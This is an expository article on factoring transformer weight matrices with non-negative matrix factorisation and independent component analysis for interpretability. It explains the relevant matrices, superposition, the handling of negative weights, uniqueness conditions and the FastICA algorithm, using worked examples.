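# Non-negative matrix factorisation and independent component analysis of transformer weights

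## Transformer weight matrices and the idea of factoring them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Training adjusts its weights, a large collection of numbers, until the network predicts the next piece of text well. The weights then hold what the network has learned, but they are stored in matrices, some with millions of entries, and a reader learns almost nothing from the individual entries. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and independent component analysis (ICA) are statistical methods that rewrite a matrix as a combination of simpler parts. If the parts of a weight matrix matched things the model does, such as recognising a name or making a plural noun more likely, a reader could study the model part by part. Experiments are needed to test whether they match. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries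 to explain how a network's weights and internal states produce its output.

### The matrices inside a transformer

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its embedding matrix holds a row of 768 numbers for each. A token's row starts the residual stream, a running vector at that token's position that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP). After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary, which give the prediction. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

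Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; it is just the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. "Reading" from it means multiplying it by a matrix, and "writing" to it means adding a vector. (Each layer also rescales its input first, a step called layer normalisation. Most of that step folds into the neighbouring matrices, and analyses of weights usually ignore it.)

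An MLP handles each position separately. For a stream vector x it computes W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out, where σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. In GPT-2 Small, W_in has 3,072 rows, four times the stream's width of 768, which is the usual ratio. Each row belongs to one MLP neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of its row with x, adds a bias and applies σ to get its activation. It then multiplies its column of W_out by the activation and adds the result to the stream. So each neuron has two weight vectors of length 768, one for reading from the stream and one for writing to it.

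Many newer models, including Llama 3, use gated MLPs. Each gated neuron has two rows of input weights, one in a "gate" matrix and one in an "up" matrix. Its activation is σ(gate row · input) times (up row · input), so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. As in an ungated MLP, the neuron's output is its activation times one fixed vector, its column of the "down" matrix (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

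Attention moves information between positions. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads, and each head has query, key and value matrices (W_Q, W_K and W_V, all 64 × 768) and an output matrix (W_O, 768 × 64). Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these matter only in pairs. If x_i is the head's input at position i, how much position i attends to position j depends on x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, and the head then writes a weighted sum of the vectors W_O W_V x_j at position i. The QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, therefore sets where the head attends, and the OV matrix, W_O W_V, sets what it copies and writes. Each has 589,824 entries but a rank (the number of independent directions a matrix carries) of at most 64, because everything has to pass through the head's 64 dimensions.

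| Matrix | Shape in GPT-2 Small | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and unembedding | 50,257 × 768 | Gives each token a vector; scores each token at the end |
| MLP input weights, per layer | 3,072 × 768 | One row per neuron, reading the stream |
| MLP output weights, per layer | 768 × 3,072 | One column per neuron, writing to the stream |
| QK matrix, per head | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | Sets where the head attends |
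| OV matrix, per head | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | Sets what the head copies and writes |

### Why entries and neurons are hard to read

Each entry of W_in connects one coordinate of the residual stream to one neuron. The choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Rotating the stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would change almost all the numbers but leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. Researchers therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis.

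Neurons do have privileged axes, because σ acts on each neuron separately and rotating the 3,072 neuron values would change what the model computes. Even so, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. This is one reason interpretability researchers talk about features more than neurons. A feature is a property of the input or upcoming output that the model represents, usually as a direction in activation space, the space of vectors that a layer computes. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

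Feature directions need not line up with neurons, and there can be more of them than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studies when this happens in small networks. Each network had to compress a list of artificial features x into a shorter vector Wx and then recover the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one example with five features and two dimensions, when the features were usually present together, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the network fitted in more of them by letting their directions overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. But rare features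 are seldom active at the same time, and the ReLU with a negative bias can remove faint signals. A version of the network without the ReLU showed no superposition.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also appear when a network has enough neurons for every feature. Researchers also disagree about how common such neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire, and found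 two unrelated concepts added at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two inputs with little in common, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the token "John" in both cases.

Other evidence concerns how many neurons a model needs at a time, rather than whether each one has a clear meaning. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the learned dictionaries meant to replace them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each pass, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already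 clean, part 1*, allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and got more mixed results. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons rises about twentyfold.

This dispute affects how much a factorisation can add. If most neurons are interpretable, an MLP already comes divided into usable parts, and any new division has to improve on them. Embedding matrices and attention heads have no such starting point. No nonlinearity acts separately on each of the 64 inner dimensions of an OV matrix, so those dimensions are as arbitrary as the coordinates of the residual stream.

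### Weights or activations

The usual response to polysemantic neurons has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on activations from one place in the model. It approximates each activation h as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, written Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths, nearly all zero. D has more columns than h has dimensions, which leaves room for features in superposition. The training objective combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the size of z, and the balance between the two affects which directions the SAE learns.

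Training SAEs takes a lot of compute and storage. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, used 4 to 16 billion training tokens for each SAE, about 20 pebibytes of saved activations, and more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Activations also depend on the input, and Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, observed that conclusions from running a model on chosen texts may not hold for other texts. They interpreted GPT-2's weights directly, mostly by checking which vocabulary items a weight vector lines up with, without using any text or running the model. A weight matrix is the same for every input, so researchers can study what a layer could do with an unusual prompt without having to think of the prompt first.

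*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also argues that findings from an SAE, or from a transcoder (a related network that imitates a whole layer), are hard to use for changing a model's behaviour by editing its weights. Both methods replace part of the model with a simpler function of a different form, which makes it hard to trace a finding back to the weights that do the computing. An explanation in terms of the weights avoids this problem.

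Weights alone also don't show which inputs the model receives. A matrix acts on every possible input vector, including many that never occur, and as Bushnaq and colleagues note, weights that read directions absent from the current activations have no effect on the output. A large part of a weight matrix could therefore describe something the model almost never does. Bushnaq and colleagues' own method factors the weights but still needs a dataset, because it chooses the parts by running the model on text and removing parts to see how the output changes. NMF and ICA need no dataset when applied only to a weight matrix, so they take less compute but can't account for which inputs are common.

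### One matrix, many factorisations

The simplest matrix is a column vector u times a row vector vᵀ. Applied to an input x, it measures how much x points along v and writes that amount of u. A factorisation expresses a larger matrix as a sum of such parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_k v_kᵀ

Each term is a weight factor, with one direction for reading and one for writing. If we stack the columns into a matrix U and the rows into a matrix Vᵀ, the sum equals the product UVᵀ. Any product of two matrices can be written as a sum of this kind. Dar and colleagues use this identity to split a head's OV matrix into as many terms as the head has dimensions, which is 64 in GPT-2 Small.

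However, such sums are never unique. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) can be written as at least three different sums. All three are exact, and the matrix entries alone give no reason to prefer one. The first is the column (1, 0) times the row (2, 1), plus the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 2), which gives each output its own part. The second is a matrix with 1.5 in every position plus a matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Its first part responds to the sum of the inputs and its second to their difference. The third adds a matrix of ones, a matrix with a single 1 in the top left corner, and a matrix with a single 1 in the bottom right, so it has one shared effect and two private ones.

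For any invertible matrix M, UVᵀ equals (UM)(M⁻¹Vᵀ), and the columns of UM and rows of M⁻¹Vᵀ can look nothing like those of U and Vᵀ. In a GPT-2 Small head, M can be any invertible 64 × 64 matrix, so the W_O and W_V that training produced are one of infinitely many pairs that give the same head. A factorisation method needs a rule for choosing among them, and that rule is an assumption about what the parts of a model are like.

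- Singular value decomposition (SVD) requires the columns to be at right angles to one another, and likewise the rows, and puts the parts in order from strongest to weakest.
- NMF allows no negative numbers in the columns or the rows, so parts can only add and never cancel.
- ICA looks for parts whose strengths, across a set of samples, are statistically independent, so that knowing one strength gives no information about the others.

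SVD is the most familiar of these and the usual point of comparison. It writes W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and Σ has non-negative numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. W is then a sum of parts σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are unit vectors and the singular value σᵢ is the part's strength. For the small matrix above, SVD gives the version with 1.5s, with strengths 3 and 1. SVD always exists, and its first k parts give the best k-part approximation to W in squared error. The parts are determined up to sign as long as the singular values differ, but when two are equal, their directions can be rotated into each other freely. *Beyond Components* (2025) applies SVD to the weight matrices of attention heads and MLP layers.

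NMF rules out that version because it uses subtraction, producing the off-diagonal 1 as 1.5 minus 0.5. NMF allows both of the others, so a rule can narrow the choice without reducing it to one. ICA can't be used here, since two rows are far too few samples to show independence.

Superposition is a reason to doubt SVD's rule in particular, because features that share too few dimensions cannot all be at right angles, and SVD never returns more parts than the rank of the matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method to an SVD that can use more parts than the rank and groups them by their effects later in the network. They allow the extra parts so that the method can handle superposition. Their method needs a long training run, whereas SVD, NMF and ICA are standard routines.

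### What researchers have factored so far

Few studies apply NMF or ICA directly to transformer weights. Most work that uses either method on language models factors activations, and the survey by Barez and colleagues presents both only as ways to factor a matrix of activations. The two kinds of study are easy to confuse because they use the same algorithms and similar terms. However, a weight matrix has an input axis and an output axis, while an activation matrix has a token axis, with one column for each position in a body of text, so the researcher can choose how many columns to collect.

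*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) factors MLP activations. It records the activations of an MLP's neurons on n tokens, which for GPT-2 Small would give a 3,072 × n matrix, and splits that matrix into k groups of neurons and a non-negative table of how strongly each group is active on each token. This is semi-NMF, a variant of NMF that allows negative numbers in the neuron groups. A factor of the activation matrix shows which neurons fire together and on which tokens, whereas a factor of W_in shows which neurons read the same direction of the residual stream, whether or not any text activates them together.

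For each layer of GPT-2 Small, Liu and Han run ICA on a million residual-stream activations. They also run it separately on the embedding matrix, with its 50,257 rows as the samples. Each row of this matrix is also the vector that its token puts into the residual stream before the first layer, so factoring the matrix describes both weights and activations. No other matrix in the table above has this property, because finding the vectors that an MLP or attention head receives requires running the model.

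## Non-negative factorisation and matrices with negative entries

NMF takes a matrix V with no negative entries and looks for two smaller matrices, also without negative entries, whose product is close to V:

V ≈ BH, with B ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0

If V has m rows and n columns and the researcher asks for k factors, B is m × k and H is k × n. One column of B times the matching row of H makes one factor. When V comes from a weight matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input, the row of H lists the inputs that the factor reads, and the column of B lists the outputs it writes to. "Close" usually means a small squared error:

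‖V − BH‖² = Σᵢⱼ (Vᵢⱼ − (BH)ᵢⱼ)²

### The multiplicative updates

Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave two simple rules for reducing this error. Start with positive numbers in B and H, then alternate between them:

H_aj ← H_aj · (BᵀV)_aj / (BᵀBH)_aj

B_ia ← B_ia · (VHᵀ)_ia / (BHHᵀ)_ia

The numerator uses the data V, and the denominator uses the current approximation BH. Where the approximation is too small, the ratio is above one and the entry grows. Ordinary gradient descent with step size η would add η(BᵀV − BᵀBH)_aj to each entry H_aj, which could push the entry below zero. Lee and Seung showed that their rule is the same step with η set to H_aj / (BᵀBH)_aj, which turns the addition into multiplication by a non-negative number. They also proved that the error never rises under this rule.

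For example, let V have rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and use one factor, with every entry of B and H starting at 1. The squared error is 11. BᵀV is (6, 3) and BᵀBH is (2, 2), so H becomes (3, 1.5) and the error falls to 2.5. Now VHᵀ is (15, 7.5) and BHHᵀ is (11.25, 11.25), so B becomes (4/3, 2/3), and BH equals V exactly. V is also the column (2, 1) times the row (2, 1), which are rescaled versions of B and H. Multiplying a column by a positive number and dividing its row by the same number leaves the product unchanged. Larger matrices take many more rounds of updates.

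### Why a ban on cancellation tends to give parts

In an exact NMF, no factor can be larger than V in any position, because the other factors cannot subtract the excess. In particular, a factor cannot connect an input to an output where V has a zero. This constraint pushes many of the factors' entries to zero. SVD does not have this constraint, because later factors can subtract any excess, as they did with the 1.5s in the earlier example.

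*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) traces the method's popularity to a 1999 article in *Nature* by Lee and Seung. They factored a matrix with one photograph of a face in each column, and the columns of B showed noses, ears and eyes. Fu and colleagues got similar parts from 13,232 face images, using 49 factors and 5,000 rounds of the updates.

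Non-negative factorisation suits photographs well because brightness is never negative and each part of a face adds to the picture without removing anything from the others. It suits transformer weights much less well because subtraction is part of what the model computes. For example, a neuron that should fire for "bank" in a text about money but not in a text about rivers needs a negative weight on whatever direction represents rivers.

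### Making the weights non-negative

Training gives weights both signs, while standard software such as scikit-learn's *NMF* takes only non-negative input. Barez and colleagues raise the same problem for activations, and warn that the preprocessing needed to remove negative values may distort their structure. A very small weight matrix is enough to show how each remedy distorts weights:

W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

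Given inputs x₁ and x₂, W computes their sum as its first output and their difference as its second. Both singular values are √2, so neither function is stronger than the other.

The simplest remedy is to take absolute values. For W, this gives a matrix of ones, which is the column (1, 1) times the row (1, 1). One non-negative factor fits this matrix with zero error, but it sends the sum to both outputs. The difference is lost, and the error does not reflect that loss. Larger matrices can lose more. A 64 × 64 matrix of 1s and −1s can have all its rows at right angles, and so compute 64 independent functions, but its absolute values still reduce to one factor. Absolute values keep the strength of each connection, which may be enough to study which neurons connect to which inputs, but not what they compute.

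Another option is to split W into a positive part W₊ = max(W, 0) and a negative part W₋ = max(−W, 0), so that W = W₊ − W₋, and factor each part separately. Here W₊ is [[1, 1], [1, 0]] and W₋ has a single 1 in the bottom right corner. The split loses no information, but it puts the two terms of x₁ − x₂ in separate factorisations, with nothing to link them. Keeping only W₊, which means clipping negative entries to zero, drops the x₂ term.

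Clipping makes more sense when the negative entries are errors. Green and Bailey (2023), in *Algorithms for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization on Noisy Data With Negative Values*, worked on astronomical data in which the true signal is positive and noise takes some measurements below zero. Even there, clipping adds a positive offset to the result, so they designed two algorithms to avoid that offset. Both algorithms still fit a non-negative signal under the noise. Since the −1 in W isn't noise, they don't solve the problem for weights.

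Stacking the two halves into one matrix keeps them linked, but the result depends on the direction of stacking. With W₊ on top of W₋, the rows are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The only exact NMF with two factors gives each input its own factor: x₁ adds to both outputs, while x₂ adds to the first and subtracts from the second. With the halves side by side, the rows are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), and the only exact NMF with two factors gives each output its own factor, one for the sum and one for the difference. A researcher who didn't already know what W computes would have no reason to prefer either direction.

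Stacking also changes what a zero means. A zero in V should mean "no connection", but half the entries of a stacked matrix are zero only because the corresponding weight has the opposite sign, and some of those weights may be strong.

The last way to get a non-negative matrix is to add a constant to every entry. Adding 1 to W gives [[2, 2], [2, 0]]. Recovering W then requires subtracting a matrix of ones, which subtracts the sum of the inputs from every output. The model has no part that does this, yet each factor of the shifted matrix has to be interpreted together with this subtraction.

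If a constant were added to a real weight matrix to remove its negative entries, NMF would mostly be fitting that constant. GPT-2 Small's MLP input matrix has about 2.4 million entries in each layer. If they followed a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, the lowest would be about five standard deviations below zero, and a constant large enough to make every entry non-negative would account for about 96% of the sum of the squared entries after the shift. With heavier tails, the share would be even larger.

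### Semi-NMF

Semi-NMF leaves the data alone and relaxes the rule. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, proposed approximating a matrix X of any signs by FGᵀ, where G must be non-negative and F may have any signs. They started from k-means clustering, which assigns each column of X to one of k groups and represents the group by its average. That is already a factorisation, with the averages in F and a table of 0s and 1s in G. Allowing any non-negative number in the table gives semi-NMF. The objective is still the squared error, ‖X − FGᵀ‖², and the algorithm alternates two steps:

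F ← XG(GᵀG)⁻¹

G_ik ← G_ik · √( [(XᵀF)⁺ + G(FᵀF)⁻]_ik / [(XᵀF)⁻ + G(FᵀF)⁺]_ik )

A⁺ keeps the positive entries of a matrix A and puts zeros elsewhere, and A⁻ does the same with the absolute values of the negative entries. The step for F is ordinary least squares. The step for G again multiplies each entry by a non-negative number, and Ding and colleagues proved that it never raises the error.

They tried the method on a 5 × 7 matrix with mixed signs. With two factors, semi-NMF had an error of 0.27944, against 0.27940 for SVD, and they took this to show that the gain in interpretability came with almost no loss of accuracy. But Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, showed that a close fit should be expected for any data. Given any factorisation AB with k factors, one can add a column to A equal to minus the sum of the others,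 with coefficients of zero. The columns now add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all k + 1 coefficients changes nothing, and one can raise the coefficients until none is negative. The result is an exact semi-NMF of AB with k + 1 factors. The best semi-NMF therefore always fits at least as well as an SVD with one factor fewer, so a low error on a weight matrix is not evidence that the weights are built from parts that add.

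Non-negativity in one factor is also never enough to determine the factors, as Donoho and Stodden (2003) pointed out in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*. For W, one exact semi-NMF gives each input its own part. Another has one part that sends the sum of the inputs to both outputs and a second that subtracts 2x₂ from the second output. The first of these is the same factor that the absolute values gave, and the second is the correction that makes the factorisation exact.

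The researcher has to decide which factor must be non-negative. For activations, a natural choice is the factor that records how strongly each neuron group is active on each token. For MLP input weights, one could require each neuron's input vector to be a non-negative mixture of shared directions. This makes some sense in an ungated MLP, where a neuron that reads a direction and a neuron that reads its opposite do different things. In a gated MLP, however, flipping the signs of a neuron's "up" row and its "down" column leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the signs in either matrix are partly arbitrary. Signs along the residual stream also depend on the choice of coordinates.

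Semi-NMF can also split a single component into several. The matrix [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] is the column (1, −1) times the row (1, −1), so it reads a difference and writes a difference. Semi-NMF needs two factors to represent it, as does NMF on the stacked halves. Most read and write directions in a trained model have mixed signs, so this problem is likely to be common.

Gillis and Kumar proved that finding the best semi-NMF is NP-hard even with one factor, so no known method is fast on every matrix. They also proved that some matrices have no best semi-NMF. They noted that the updates of Ding and colleagues cannot change an entry of G once it reaches zero, and may stop at a point that is not even a local optimum.

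### When the factors are unique

Both splitting and shifting turned W into a multiple of [[1, 1], [1, 0]], which has more than one exact NMF with two factors:

- Input x₁ goes to both outputs as one part, and x₂ goes to the first output as another.
- The sum x₁ + x₂ goes to the first output as one part, and x₁ goes to the second output as another.

Each factorisation is a reasonable account of what the matrix does, but they differ on whether the model has a part that computes a sum. A continuous range of factorisations lies between them. For any t from 0 to 1, the column (1 − t, 1) times the row (1, 0), plus the column (1, 0) times the row (t, 1), gives the same matrix.

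Each row of V can be treated as a point, and the rows of H as the edges of a cone that has to contain all the points and stay where every coordinate is non-negative. Here the points are (1, 1) and (1, 0). One edge has to pass through (1, 0), but the other can lie anywhere between (1, 1) and the vertical axis, so V has more than one factorisation. The matrix with W₊ stacked on W₋ also had a point at (0, 1), which fixed the second edge and left only one factorisation.

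*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) calls an exact NMF identifiable if every other exact NMF with the same number of factors differs only in the order and scale of the factors. This requires that no column of B has non-zero entries everywhere that another column does, and likewise for the rows of H. If one column does, subtracting a little of the other column from it and adjusting the rows of H to compensate gives a second exact NMF. With two factors, the condition on columns and rows is also sufficient. Gillis and Rajkó study when some columns are unique even though others are not. In the example above, the row (1, 0) and the column (1, 0) appear in every exact NMF, but they belong to different factors, so neither factor is fully fixed.

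With more factors, the exact NMF is guaranteed to be unique if both B and H are separable. B is separable if each factor has a row of B where only that factor is nonzero, and H is separable if each factor has such a column of H. Donoho and Stodden proved a related result for collections of images in which every part has a pixel of its own and every combination of parts appears. They tested NMF on 256 drawings of a figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. It recovered all 16 limb positions, but the torso, which is the same in every drawing, left traces in several of the other factors. A constant added to a weight matrix is likely to cause the same problem, since it is also present in every row.

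For MLP input weights, separability would mean that each factor has a neuron that uses only that factor, and a residual stream coordinate that belongs only to that factor. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, such neurons may exist. Such coordinates are much less likely, because the stream's coordinates are arbitrary. The requirement that every combination appears cannot be met even for modest numbers of parts. Ten limbs with four positions each would need over a million rows, and a layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons.

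Gillis and Rajkó say that most datasets don't meet separability for both factors. A weaker guarantee is the sufficiently scattered condition. For B it requires that non-negative combinations of its rows can produce every non-negative vector x with

x₁ + … + x_k ≥ √(k − 1) · ‖x‖

These vectors form a round cone that just touches each face of the non-negative region. The rows of B must spread out enough to surround this cone, but they don't have to reach the corners as they do under separability. The condition also includes a mild technical requirement. If B and H both meet the condition and k equals the rank of V, the exact NMF is unique. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) describes this condition as one of the most relaxed that guarantees uniqueness.

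A matrix without zeros can have a unique NMF, which matters when factorising shifted weights or absolute values. Donoho and Stodden argued that if every entry of V is positive, there are many factorisations because the edges of the cone can be tilted. Their construction uses as many factors as V has columns, however, and there are exceptions with fewer factors. For example, let the six columns of H be the six permutations of (1, 0.3, 0), and let B = Hᵀ. Both matrices are sufficiently scattered, so BH has a unique NMF with three factors, although all 36 of its entries are positive.

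Trained weights could meet the sufficiently scattered condition, but this is hard to check. The condition applies to the factors rather than to V, so one has to factor the matrix first, and testing the condition is then NP-hard. The theorems also cover only exact factorisations. A trained weight matrix generally has a high rank, so an NMF with a few dozen factors can only approximate it.

When the factors are not unique, a method may return mixtures of the real ones. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with topics found in 1,683 news articles. A standard topic model with no guarantee of uniqueness spread the words of one White House scandal over several topics, while a method with a guarantee put them in one. If a factorisation of transformer weights returned a mixed factor, it would look polysemantic, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a property of the model.

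### Starting points and the number of factors

The algorithm may not find the best factorisation, even if it is unique. Lee and Seung noted that the squared error is convex (every local minimum is a global one) in B alone and in H alone, but not in both together, so the algorithm should be expected to find only a local optimum. The result depends on the starting values of B and H. If V has several exact factorisations, the updates will stay at any of them, because a perfect fit makes every update ratio equal to one.

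By default, scikit-learn builds its starting point from an SVD of the matrix when the number of factors is no larger than either dimension, and uses random numbers otherwise. Getting the same factors twice from the SVD start is very little evidence that they reflect the matrix. Several random starts are a better test, because factors that recur across them probably depend more on the matrix than on the start. For semi-NMF, Gillis and Kumar built a starting point from their k + 1 construction and found that it usually did worse than random ones, despite its guarantee on the error.

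The researcher also has to choose k, and the choice affects every factor. SVD's first part stays the same however many parts are computed, but NMF's factors can change. For the earlier example, [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the best single factor is the part with 1.5 in every position, which no exact NMF can contain. Going from one factor to two therefore replaces the old factor instead of adding to it. If k equals the number of columns, V has an exact NMF in which each column is its own factor, and the researcher learns nothing new.

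In *TASTY*, Moudgalya, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) applied NMF to the activations, rather than the weights, of CodeBERT, a transformer trained on program code. With three factors, they found one for the tokens that mark the start and end of the input, one for whitespace and one for the main body of the functions. With eight, they found separate factors for access modifiers (words such as "public"), identifier names, parentheses and individual functions. They chose the number of factors according to how much detail they wanted, and warned that different runs can give dissimilar results.

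That freedom is useful for exploring a model, but it makes it hard to say how many parts the model has. The error is little help, because the lowest achievable error never rises as k grows. Superposition suggests that k may need to exceed the rank of the weight matrix, which NMF allows. But most uniqueness results assume that k equals the rank, so most of the available guarantees don't apply when k is larger.

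## Independent component analysis and what counts as a sample

ICA accepts negative entries, so it doesn't need the preparation that NMF does. It chooses among factorisations by how the strengths of the parts vary across a set of samples. The method comes from signal processing, where each sample is a moment in time. For example, when several microphones record the same group of people talking, ICA recovers the separate voices. A weight matrix contains no recordings, so anyone who applies ICA to one first has to decide what the samples are.

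### Mixing, centring and whitening

ICA models the data as

X = AS

X has a row for each measured variable and a column for each sample. Each row of S is a source, with one value per sample, and the corresponding column of A is the direction in which that source moves the data. In the microphone example, S holds the voices and A holds the loudness of each voice at each microphone. ICA estimates A and S from X alone by assuming that the sources are statistically independent.

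The first step is centring, which subtracts each variable's average and leaves A unchanged. The second is whitening, which makes the variables uncorrelated, with a variance of one in every direction. It multiplies the data by ED^(−1/2)Eᵀ, where the columns of E are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix C and the diagonal entries of D are the corresponding eigenvalues.

Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, call whitening "only half ICA". Whitened data are uncorrelated with unit variance, and so, by convention, are the sources, so the mixing matrix between them must be orthogonal. That leaves only a rotation to find, which for d variables has d(d − 1)/2 unknowns instead of d². Whitening can't find the rotation, because rotating white data gives white data again. Uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. For example, if a pair of variables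 takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often, the two are uncorrelated, but whenever the first is 1 the second must be 0.

It is common to describe ICA as SVD, or principal component analysis (PCA, which is SVD on centred data), without the orthogonality. This is only half right. Let A have the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. PCA returns two perpendicular directions, the stronger at about 32 degrees, and neither is a column of A. ICA can return the true columns. However, it still requires the sources to be uncorrelated, which means that the rows of S are at right angles. If the SVD of the centred data is UΣVᵀ, then ICA with a full set of components gives, up to scale,

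X = (UΣRᵀ)(RVᵀ)

where R is a rotation, and PCA is the case where R changes nothing. On a weight matrix, ICA therefore frees one side of the weight factors and keeps the other side orthogonal.

When the columns of A are not at right angles, the direction in which a source contributes to the data differs from the direction used to measure it. In this example, the first source contributes along (1, 0), but its value is x₁ − x₂, which is measured along (1, −1). Liu and Han keep both directions for every component, one to read its strength from an activation and one to write it back.

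### Why non-Gaussian directions reveal the sources

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent variables is close to Gaussian, and a sum of two is usually closer to Gaussian than either one. A direction that mixes several sources should therefore look more Gaussian than one that isolates a single source. ICA searches for the rotation of the whitened data that makes the outputs as far from Gaussian as possible.

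Excess kurtosis makes this exact. For a variable y with mean zero and unit variance it is E[y⁴] − 3, where E is the average over samples. Take two independent sources with unit variance and the same excess kurtosis k, and mix them at angle t:

y = s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t

The average of y⁴ is (k + 3)cos⁴t + 6 cos²t sin²t + (k + 3)sin⁴t. Subtracting 3, which equals 3(cos²t + sin²t)², leaves

k(cos⁴t + sin⁴t)

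The excess kurtosis of y equals k when y is one of the sources and falls to k/2 at 45 degrees. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, has k = 3, so an equal mixture of two Laplace sources has an excess kurtosis of 1.5. An equal mixture of 100 has 0.03, which is hard to tell from the Gaussian value of zero. For light-tailed sources k is negative and mixing raises the kurtosis towards zero, so ICA uses its absolute value.

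### The FastICA step

FastICA starts from a random unit vector w and repeats one update on the whitened samples x:

w ← E[x G′(w·x)] − E[G″(w·x)] w

It then rescales w to length one. G is the contrast function, which measures how non-Gaussian the output w·x is, and G′ and G″ are its first and second derivatives. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) gives the two standard choices as −exp(−s²/2) and log cosh(as)/a, with a between 1 and 2. Kurtosis corresponds to s⁴, which practitioners tend to avoid because the fourth power can let a few extreme samples dominate.

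With G(s) = s⁴/4, the update becomes E[x(w·x)³] − 3w. For the two sources above, with w at angle t, this equals k(cos³t, sin³t), so each step cubes the tangent of the angle. Starting 40 degrees from the first source, w moves to 31 degrees, then 12, then 0.5. If w starts at exactly 45 degrees, it stays there, but any small error pushes it towards one of the sources.

For Gaussian data the two terms of the update cancel, so only the non-Gaussian part of the data moves w. Ricci and colleagues studied data with one non-Gaussian direction among many Gaussian ones, assuming unlimited samples. They found that as the number of dimensions grows, a single full step from a random start lands almost exactly on the non-Gaussian direction. Without the second term, the result is hardly better aligned with that direction than the random start.

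FastICA finds more components either by keeping each new w orthogonal to the earlier ones, or by updating all the w vectors together and making them orthogonal again after each step. Liu and Han use the second method, modified because a few components of language-model activations tend to keep oscillating.

### When the components are unique

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a New Concept?*, gave the conditions under which the data determine the sources. The sources must be independent, at most one may be Gaussian, and the columns of A must be linearly independent, so there can be no more sources than dimensions. Any other factorisation that meets these conditions has the same sources, up to order, sign and scale. Fixing each source's variance at one settles the scale. Flipping the signs of a source and its column in A leaves their product unchanged, so the sign is arbitrary.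 Liu and Han label the positive and negative sides of each component separately.

ICA cannot separate two independent Gaussian sources because, at equal variance, they form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that when several sources are Gaussian, ICA can still recover the non-Gaussian ones. The remaining components are arbitrary mixtures of the Gaussian sources, and they appear in the output alongside the recovered sources.

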